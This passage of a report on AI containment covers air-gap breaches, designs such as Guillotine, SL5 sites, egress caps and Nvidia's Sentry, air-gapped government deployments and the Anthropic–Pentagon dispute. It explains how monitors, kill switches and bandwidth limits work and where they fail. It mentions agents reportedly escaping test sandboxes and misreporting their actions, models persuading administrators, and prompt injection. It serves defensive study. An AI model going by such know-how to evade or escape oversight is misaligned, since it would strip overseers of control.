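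All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. In most cases the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer and waited for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. In the rest, they seem to have had a collaborator on site. All were designed for spying, and at least one also carried out sabotage. About half could send information out but could not receive commands, and most of the others could carry out only a few simple ones.

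Laboratory researchers have repeatedly shown that isolated machines can leak data through physical signals, a form of the covert channel that Lampson described, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used such a channel. ESET advises defenders to deal with USB drives first, which seems sensible for a site worried about ordinary spies, since every known attacker used USB drives.

The finding fits the 2008 infection and Stuxnet. Air gaps have failed mostly because people carried something across in the course of their work. Air gaps have also made attacks harder, since an intruder needs a person to carry the malware in and malware that can survive without a connection, and may wait weeks for a response. ESET attributes all the cases to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, patient groups that often work for governments.

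The count of 17 is weak evidence of how often air gaps fail. Nobody knows how many isolated networks there are, and a network that keeps attackers out produces no incident report. Some breaches also go undetected. Security companies find new malware largely through data that their products send back from customers' computers, which isolated computers do not send. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knows three only from leaked documents. Discovery can take even longer. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) describes sabotage malware from 2005 that researchers uncovered only in 2026, though it was not built to cross air gaps.

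A bigger limitation of this record for AI containment is that all these attackers started outside. Much of their effort went into getting a program in and keeping some contact with it, whereas an AI that a laboratory is trying to contain is already inside and may not need orders. It would still have to get something out. The 2008 infection offers some hope that isolation can prevent that, at least with a crude program, but ESET's cases show that data can leave on a drive without the carrier suspecting anything. None of these programs could talk to the staff or write a useful report that the staff would want to take out of the building.

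### Current guidance for industrial plants

Governments now advise plants to prepare for disconnection, but don't ask most of them to stay disconnected all the time. The most recent advice is *CI Fortify* (2026), published in July by the Australian Signals Directorate with its US counterpart CISA and other partners. In a notice, the Australian agency names advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable. CISA had started its own programme in May. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the programme is non-binding and that it tells operators to assume that outside links may fail and intruders may already be inside.

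*CI Fortify* distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means vital systems share no switches, routers, processors or other active equipment with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect those systems and keep them running. An operator needs separation first, because a plant that depends on the head office's servers for logins, backups or the correct time may stop working when someone cuts the link.

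The guidance illustrates gradual disconnection with a fictional electricity company. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links to its business networks, then the less important links to other operators, and finally isolates the control systems completely. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step and keeps a printed copy of the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodic tests that isolate all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal that it depends on another.

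The agencies have little confidence in logical isolation. They call virtual networks, which divide shared equipment by software settings, "minimally effective" and acceptable only as an interim measure. They also acknowledge that isolated systems miss updates and are hard to monitor from outside. They warn that staff at isolated sites depend on removable drives, and that even the computers that check those drives for malware may be out of date.

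Operators keep connecting their plants despite these warnings because connections save money and work. The NCSC lists real-time analysis, remote monitoring and predictive maintenance, which uses machine data to spot faults before they cause a breakdown. Some of this work now runs in the cloud, and the Australian guidance tells operators to record every cloud connection, including those to "private" clouds. It also accepts that full isolation may not be feasible for operators with many scattered sites or services that need the internet, and advises them to encrypt traffic over shared lines, strengthen the network boundary and be ready to rebuild their systems quickly. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the training organisation SANS, similarly treats isolation as an objective that operators can meet in several ways.

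The NCSC asks operators to write a business case for each connection, naming a senior person responsible for the risk and stating whether the link would make isolation harder in an emergency. It also describes a compromise for sites with data diodes, in which the operator cuts every other link but leaves the outward diode running so that people elsewhere can still monitor the plant.

A data diode passes traffic in only one direction, so it would not preserve a service that has to send answers back. A plant that relies on a cloud AI to plan its repairs loses that AI when it disconnects, so its staff must still know how to plan repairs themselves.

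## Engineering designs for isolated AI data centres

In every recorded attack on an air-gapped network, the attacker started outside it. Engineers who design isolated data centres for AI have to stop outside attackers from stealing the model weights, and some also plan for a hostile model that is already running on the machines. Much of the same equipment serves both purposes, but the requirements sometimes conflict. Most of the strongest designs have not yet been built.

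### Guillotine, layer by layer

Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, treats the model itself as the attacker. It combines software that supervises the model, chips that keep the model separate from that software, rules for network connections, and switches that can disconnect or destroy the machines.

The supervising software is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate. An ordinary cloud hypervisor is complicated because it must share one computer among many customers. Guillotine's hypervisor would supervise only AI models and would not have to share a processor with them, so it could be much smaller, with less code that might contain flaws. Mickens and colleagues want its developers to prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of error, as other teams have done for small systems such as seL4. They admit that such proofs take a lot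 of work.

A model running on Guillotine cannot operate any device directly. To send a message, it writes a request in shared memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor reads the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the network card itself, leaves the result in the shared memory and signals back. Disks and GPUs work the same way. The hypervisor can therefore record, alter or refuse anything the model sends or receives. A cap on the number of signals stops the model from overloading the hypervisor.

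Deciding what is reasonable is a harder problem, and Mickens and colleagues leave most of it to their misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box. The detector might filter questions and answers, or look for dangerous patterns inside the model and change its computation as it runs. Either way, the hypervisor can only enforce the detector's decisions.

The model and the hypervisor would run on separate processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor's cores would be wired to the model's memory, but the model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor could halt a model's core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase information hidden in its circuits, or turn it off.

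Once a model has loaded, the hardware also stops it from creating new executable code, so it can't rewrite itself into something more capable. Apple's chips already protect their core software in a similar way. The rule would be awkward for today's agents, which spend much of their time writing and running programs. An operator would have to run those programs on another machine and contain that machine too. Guillotine would probably also slow a model down, since all traffic between the model and the GPUs goes through the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues accept that their design makes models more expensive to run but don't say by how much.

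The Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself on the network with a digital certificate from an AI regulator, which warns the computer at the other end that it is connected to a potentially dangerous model. The hypervisor refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors to stop models working together to improve themselves. Two models could still leave messages for each other on an ordinary website, unless the detector detected the messages.

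The physical layer makes the stricter of the design's six isolation levels possible:

1. Standard: the model uses its ports under normal supervision.
2. Probation: the administrators restrict some ports or record more of the traffic.
3. Severed: every port closes, but the processors keep running so that people can examine the model.
4. Offline: the processors power down, and electromechanical switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse.
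5. Decapitation: the switches damage the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the system can restart.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

The switches would also have to cut off any backup power. The hypervisor can move a model to a stricter isolation level by itself, but not to a looser one. Of the seven administrators, any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. A model that relied on persuasion would therefore have to win over five administrators to be released. It would need the same number to stop them from tightening its isolation, because that would leave only two who might vote to do so. As written, the rule also lets any three administrators destroy the data centre, which its owner would probably want to change.

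Mickens and colleagues do not report a working version of Guillotine. Verified hypervisors, tamper-evident casings and devices that enforce a vote among administrators all exist, but somebody would still have to design and manufacture the processors. Developers have little reason to pay for them, so the proposal would have regulators require Guillotine for models that pose a systemic risk, inspect the sites in person, and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

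### Security levels for model weights

Other designs aim to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states, and a system at SL5 could stop even the operations those states care about most.

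Higher security levels require more isolation. Among the requirements Mickens and colleagues summarise, model weights must stay on servers from SL2 upwards, with no copies on personal devices. At SL4 and SL5, models must run inside confidential-computing hardware, which prevents the rest of the computer from accessing the memory they use. According to a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this technique depends on guarantees including hardware isolation of the processor and memory, and a cryptographic check that confirms which software is running. RAND warns that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far they can be isolated.

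*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes in much more detail what SL5 would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The authors' non-profit task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

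The outer part of an SL5 site is a network with no connection to the outside world. It can join several buildings, including a distant office, over lines that are each encrypted by two devices from different suppliers. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks for the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in one building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped as well, but this is a loose use of the term, because researchers elsewhere on the site can query the models over a link that limits the rate of outgoing data.

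The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Entry vestibules stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person, and shielded cabinets in the enclaves block stray radio signals. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the secure areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

Training would suffer most. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly to each other, so anything too large for the capped link has to travel on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites may be infeasible. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day by disk. They also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link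 against a determined state.

The chips aren't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protections, and that commercial suppliers don't design against physical attack. They want AI chips that can block the host computer from reading their memory, whatever software the host runs. This conflicts with Guillotine, whose supervisor needs to inspect everything the model does. A site that used both would have to put the supervisor inside the protected area and trust it with the weights. The Thiergart draft counts a model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider threat, but it has no measures specific to misaligned AI yet and relies on defences against spies that also apply to it.

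RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower design, an SL5 centre that only runs finished models. It would use data diodes and strict partitions between its parts, with formally verified protocols for passing data among them. RAND thinks such a centre could be built today from proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND doesn't suggest it for general use because it would have few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

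Developers say little about which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it introduced protections called ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4, and said they should stop most attackers, including criminal groups. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. That would correspond roughly to SL3 without protection against the best-placed insiders.

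A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither the laboratories nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though it says their contributions don't imply endorsement. The draft's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that few people involved think any company has reached SL5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't get companies to SL5 and proposes a national effort. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a public draft that analyses the gaps in AI data centres' security and offers only basic recommendations.

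### Egress limits and copying time

Egress limits suit weights because the files are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise them or pass them on by word of mouth either, as a spy could with an idea. The time a thief needs to copy a file out over a network is

time = size / rate

One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives defenders much longer to notice. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights aren't secret, but copying a secret model of the same size, 1.56 terabytes, would take about 144 days at the slower speed.

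Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the computers behind it undetected. The laboratory would set the rate according to the model's size and how long it wants to delay a thief.

A popular service can't accept such a low cap. Suppose a model sends 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second to each of 100,000 people at once. At 16 bits per token, which is enough to number 65,536 different tokens, the traffic is

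50 × 16 × 100,000 = 80,000,000 bits per second

or 80 megabits per second. A cap that lets this through also lets a terabyte of weights out in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. To make the theft take a year, the operator would have to set the cap at about 0.25 megabits per second, which is enough for roughly 320 people at a time. That might suit a research laboratory, but it would be useless to a company with millions of customers.

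The 28-hour figure slightly overstates how vulnerable a large service is, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for customers, who would complain. If the thief hid the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic, copying them would take about 116 days. A cap on a busy service can therefore help, but only if the operator is also good at spotting unusual traffic. Thieves can shorten the copying time by storing each weight in fewer bits, though this usually lowers the model's quality.

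A laboratory can make a low cap on outgoing data more tolerable by sending less out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results inside the enclave, or removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. That reasoning can help show what the model was trying to do, so somebody would have to monitor it inside the enclave.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress limits, which control the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic said its security systems could also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It did not publish the rate, but expected to eventually lower it enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult. Because Anthropic also has to send answers to many customers, its protection probably depends as much on detection as on the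 rate limit.

A tight egress limit can keep a model from copying itself out over the network, but it does much less to contain the model's ordinary outputs. At 1 megabit per second, about 40 pages of plain text can leave every second, which is enough for a model to send malware or manipulate somebody. Research secrets can be small too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a person can give some away in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. A rival could also train an imitation on the model's answers without access to the weights.

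### Nvidia's Sentry

In September 2026, Nvidia announced Sentry, which it designed for data centres that stay connected. In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) said it was responding to reports from several leading laboratories that agents had broken out of test environments and that some of them had misreported what they did. It compared the platform to web browsers, which became safer when they began isolating each page in its own sandbox.

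Sentry works alongside OpenShell, a free program that runs each agent in a sandbox with a supervisor outside it. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* page, an agent starts with no access and gets only the permissions its task requires. The supervisor can let an agent read from an online service while blocking it from changing anything there. It also holds the real passwords and adds them to a request only after the request passes its checks. OpenShell can run on an air-gapped site as well as in the cloud.

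Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. The agent runs on the server's main processor, and its only path to the model goes through the BlueField. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a gateway on this path that decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Sentry also inspects the memory the agent is using, to see whether anyone has tampered with its software. It does not rely on the agent or the server's own software to report what is happening. Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds.

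Like Guillotine, Sentry runs its supervisor on hardware the supervised program can't reach. But Sentry supervises the agent's software, while the model may be running elsewhere and serving many other agents, so an operator can cut off one agent without interrupting the others. An agent without a model can't decide what to do next, though any program it has already started may keep running until the sandbox stops it. Sentry counts as logical isolation even though it has its own processor, because it is software on a connected machine and has no switch for disconnecting cables.

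Nvidia's Sentry acts within milliseconds of identifying a problem. It can enforce a clear rule, such as a ban on contacting a particular server, almost immediately, but it will have more trouble with an agent that does harm through a series of permitted steps. Nvidia also uses AI models to look for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour, but these models can make mistakes. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes the system as a safety net and not a universal off switch. Sentry has no effect on agents running on other hardware.

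### How practical isolation is

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues rated isolation as practical and potentially strong but weak on scalability, meaning how well a safety argument based on isolation would hold for much more powerful AI. These are expert judgements about isolation in general, and individual designs differ a good deal.

| Design | What it isolates | Status | Main cost or delay |
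|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | A model from every device and network | Proposal | New processors, a verified hypervisor and probably new laws |
| SL5 site | Weights and research systems from outside networks | Draft standard, aimed at 2028–29 | Secure buildings, vetted staff and severe limits on training across sites |
| RAND's inference centre | Finished models from spies and saboteurs | Proposal using existing technology | Fixed software, few connections and restricted access |
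| Egress limit | Weights from anyone copying them over a network | In use at Anthropic | Fewer users as the cap gets tighter |
| Sentry with OpenShell | Agents from systems they have no permission to use | Announced; OpenShell is available | Nvidia's hardware on the servers that run the agents |

The first rating, for practicality, fits sandboxes and loose egress limits best, because a developer can add them to a running service. It also fits RAND's inference centre, but only for customers who can do without frequent updates. It doesn't fit Guillotine, which would require a chip maker to spend years on a product that few companies have asked for. An SL5 site falls in between, because a wealthy laboratory could probably build one but would have to start years before it was sure it needed one. The laboratory might also fall behind a competitor that could still train across several data centres.

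Isolation is best supported as a defence against theft. A bandwidth cap limits how fast even a skilled thief can copy a model out, provided that the cap works and nobody carries out a disk. There is much less evidence about whether isolation can contain a capable model that is trying to get out. Nobody has tested such a model against Guillotine or an SL5 site, since neither exists, and none of these designs has a reliable way to judge whether a model's answers are safe to act on.

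Isolation seems to scale poorly because, as theorists argued, a more capable model would be better at finding flaws and persuading people. Financial incentives may partly offset this. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI takes over AI research, a laboratory will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a laboratory would lose less by keeping the model in an enclave, but it would also have a strong reason to run huge numbers of agents there and act on their results quickly, leaving people less time to check them.

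A developer could also isolate a model only while testing it. RAND's inference centre or an SL5 enclave might suit this, since a test needs far fewer users than a public service. But once the developer puts copies on connected servers for its customers, the isolated site no longer protects the weights, because a thief could try to steal them from those servers.

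## Observed practice on air-gapped government networks

Nobody has built Guillotine or an SL5 site, but government agencies have been putting commercial AI models on isolated networks since 2024. Most public information about these installations comes from the companies that sell them and the agencies that use them. The agencies mainly want to protect their secrets, and any containment of the model is largely a side effect.

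### GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret, an air-gapped cloud. A Microsoft executive said this was the first time a major language model had run fully apart from the internet (Fortune, 2024). Spy agencies wanted AI to help them analyse a growing mass of classified material, but feared that a connected model might leak it.

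The air gap surrounds the whole cloud, so officials inside still use the model over a network, with many of the tools that commercial customers have. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, described the technology as "picked up out of the commercial domain" and moved into the air-gapped cloud. GPT-4 had been public for almost 14 months by then, but the government still had to accredit it before anyone could use it for top-secret work, and Chappell would not predict when that would happen.

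Chappell said officials could add their own data to the model, build their own workflows around it and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning, which is further training, can change how a model behaves. A fine-tuned copy on a secret network may therefore differ from any version OpenAI tested, and OpenAI has no connection to the network that would let it notice a problem.

### Weights in a briefcase

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI's representatives brought the model's weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The guards were there to protect OpenAI's secrets. A few months later, the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, where the laboratory's secrets also needed protection.

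Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that researchers would use the Venado supercomputer to study, among other things, how plutonium ages. They can also simulate how a damaged or ageing weapon would behave, which matters because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Los Alamos shares Venado with two other nuclear laboratories, Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco. Users reach the model from their desktop computers, much as they would any chatbot, so the isolated network has to serve people in at least two states.

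The laboratory didn't explain in its announcement how it updates the model or who reviews what people ask it. A newer version would presumably need another delivery by hand.

Other scientists had been using Venado for open research, and moving it to the secure network cut off a number of their projects. This was a big reason the laboratory decided to add two more supercomputers, one for weapons and one for less sensitive work. An organisation with both secret and open work may have to buy separate computers for each.

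Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Staff at an isolated site can turn off the power at any time, but they will be slower to do so if hundreds of colleagues rely on the machine.

### Google's disconnected cloud

Google sells its cloud software on racks of hardware that a customer keeps in its own building. One version, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, needs no connection to Google or the internet, even for administration, and is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Another version stays connected, and Google manages its software updates.

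Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how the air-gapped version is delivered and installed. Google surveys the site and designs the installation, and a hardware supplier ships the finished racks. Someone then downloads the software on a connected computer, copies it to a portable drive and carries it in. Before installing it, staff compute a checksum, a short code derived from the contents of the files, and compare it with the one Google supplied. This check detects whether the files changed after Google sent them, but not whether the software is safe.

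Updates also need manual work. For a smaller version of the product, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* tells staff to prepare a laptop, download the files from Google's online storage and transfer them to the machine that will install them. Google suggests using a hard drive or a thumb drive for the original installation. Thumb drives also carried the malware in all 17 attacks on air-gapped networks that ESET reviewed, so the customer has to guard the same route it relies on for updates.

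Google's air-gapped product meters use of the model, as cloud services typically do, but customers see the readings and Google does not. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers get audit logs and detailed control over who has access. In April 2026 Google added a gateway that logs every request to a model, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), which also introduced software for running agents entirely within the customer's boundary.

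Cloud software and an air gap can work together. The software's logical isolation separates users and programs from one another, and the air gap cuts all of them off from outside networks. A software flaw might let an agent reach another department's systems without giving it a path to the internet.

But some features of a cloud make it harder to stop. Google lets customers spread an air-gapped system over several data centres so that important work continues if one fails. The work would also continue if someone deliberately turned one off. A customer who wanted a physical kill switch would need one at every site, and would have to make sure the backup system didn't restart the work elsewhere.

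Palmer (2025) announced that the US Defense Department had authorised Google's product, which already had Top Secret accreditation, for Secret data. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. In April 2026 the hosting company Cirrascale began offering Gemini, Google's main AI model, on a single Dell machine with eight GPUs, according to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Cirrascale sells both connected and fully air-gapped versions. The machine uses confidential computing, which would help protect Google's model weights from the customer who holds the machine.

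Isolation is feasible for a finished model that serves a limited group of people, if they have the hardware and staff. RAND proposed its secure inference centre for roughly these customers.

### Isolation for the sake of secrecy

Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) made the general case for air-gapped AI in *Securing Intelligence*, a technical report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. They had funding from the US Air Force's AI programme. Their concern is models that an organisation uses through a cloud company's programming interface. They point out that the company can see every question its customers ask, and cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also mention data-protection laws, the risks of relying on foreign companies, hidden biases that could affect decisions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will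 read.

An air gap helps with some of these problems. It would have kept Samsung's code from reaching OpenAI, though a private installation with an internet connection would have done the same. It protects less against prompt injection, because a document that someone carries in can still contain hidden instructions. The model might follow them and corrupt a report, even if it can't send anything to the attacker. An air gap also doesn't remove a model's bias, but it does give the customer a fixed version to test, which the cloud company can't suddenly change.

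The abstract by Viggh and Tsagaratos lists no drawbacks of isolation, such as the interrupted research at Los Alamos or the work of carrying in every update. It also leaves out the threats that worry Mickens and colleagues, such as a model that tries to escape or works against its operators. The attackers and snoops it describes are all people or companies.

An agency that wants to protect secrets brings the model to its data and lets it read as much as its users need, whereas an agency that distrusted the model would keep it away from anything valuable. Vox reported that the model at Los Alamos can draw on highly secret research data about nuclear weapons. The laboratory does use further separation inside its closed system, keeping some nuclear data on physical media instead of an accessible network. But the air gap itself doesn't limit what the model can do with the material it is allowed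 to see.

The isolation would still help against a misbehaving model. The model could not attack computers on the internet or copy its weights to an outside server unless somebody had left a connection open or carried something out. But it could give scientists subtly wrong results, and they might act on them. The existing installations provide little evidence about either possibility, because nobody has published a test of a model trying to escape from one, and an agency might well keep an incident on a classified network secret.

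### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the switch

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was partly about who controls a model once it is inside a classified system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

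Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is odd to threaten both, since the first treats Anthropic as a threat to national security and the second treats it as essential.

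Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

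The government argued in a court filing that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's four-page risk assessment relied on Anthropic having backdoor access, a hidden way to reach Claude after the department had deployed it. If Anthropic had such access, it could interfere with a military operation in progress, and the network would not be properly isolated.

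Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no such access. It said that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company can't see how anyone uses it, has no technical ability to control it, and has no kill switch. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the filing, adds that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can choose its own contractors, but objects to the use of a law against deliberate sabotage and argues that the Pentagon did not properly consider narrower measures.

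By August the government had backed away from the backdoor claim, and the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic, given the company's public criticism. The court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

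A second case, over a designation under a different law, had the opposite outcome. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny.

The department could have reason to worry about Claude even if it has no backdoor. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" but said the department still had reason to worry because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that AI models in general are unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might add new restrictions later.

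A developer has most of its influence over a model during training, before the model reaches a classified network. In principle, a hostile developer could build harmful behaviour into a model in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did with their program, and a customer's tests might not find it. An air gap does not protect against a fault already present on delivery. This is a reason to test every supplier's models carefully, but the California court saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own.

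The appeals ruling has worried other technology companies. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The September ruling stands until it does.

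### What the vendor can no longer do

If Anthropic's account is right, the Pentagon was always the only party that could stop Claude on its own networks. Isolating a network reassures a military customer, but it also prevents the vendor from doing most of what it does to keep its model safe.

Monitoring is the clearest loss. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect some harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions in the contract. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, only people working for the government or its contractors could have noticed.

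Government officials would reasonably answer that a private company should not be able to watch or interrupt military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. An air gap prevents vendor monitoring and interruption more reliably than a contract can. It also leaves log review to the organisation most tempted to misuse the model.

Repairs are also slower on an isolated network. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. On an isolated network, someone would first have to notice the fault and be allowed to describe it to an outsider, which may be difficult if the prompts are secret. The vendor would then have to prepare a correction for staff to check and carry in. An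 advantage of this slower process is that the vendor can't install a bad update without the customer's help.

A cloud provider can also withdraw a model from a customer who abuses it, but a vendor whose model is on a disconnected network can only ask the customer to stop. The customer may be slow to do so. The Pentagon called Claude a serious risk and still allowed up to 180 days to remove it. A server can be shut down quickly, but the Pentagon probably needed time to find replacements.

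The vendor's one remaining form of leverage is that it can refuse to deliver new versions. A speaker at the May hearing said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". A customer who wants to keep up therefore needs regular deliveries. A refusal would not stop the copy already running behind the air gap, but that copy would get no further repairs from the people who know it best.

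## Observed practice when AI is sold as a cloud service

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can see what customers ask, refuse some requests and cut a customer off. It would give up these powers by installing the model on a classified network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on how they use these powers. The reports also describe customers who came back soon after a ban.

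### What a provider can do

The weights stay on machines the provider controls, so every request has to pass through its systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, contains examples of most of the steps a provider can take:

1. Before someone uses the model, the provider can check who and where they are. Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail.
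2. When a request arrives, a classifier (a program that recognises particular kinds of material) can block it.
3. The provider can log requests and answers, so that investigators can look for patterns across many conversations or accounts.
4. It can limit how many requests each customer sends, which also slows down anyone who is collecting answers to train a rival model.
5. It can change or withdraw the model without any work by its customers. With Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of some conversations, because attackers had used such edits to make the model reveal its reasoning.
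6. It can ban an account, or every account it has traced to one organisation.

The provider may have agreed to limits on these powers. Some services promise zero data retention, meaning they keep no record of what customers send. Companies with confidential data value that promise, but it leaves investigators with little to examine.

### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the original case for letting people use a model without giving them a copy. AI researchers were then debating which models and code they could safely publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as a file, and that people can be allowed to use the tool in certain ways without having the file.

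Publishing only some of the information about a model is a poor way to control how people use it, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good purposes generally knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Users could do nothing with it as published, but anyone who found substitute code online could use it however they liked. A developer also can't take back a published file if the model turns out to be dangerous, or stop people from sharing it.

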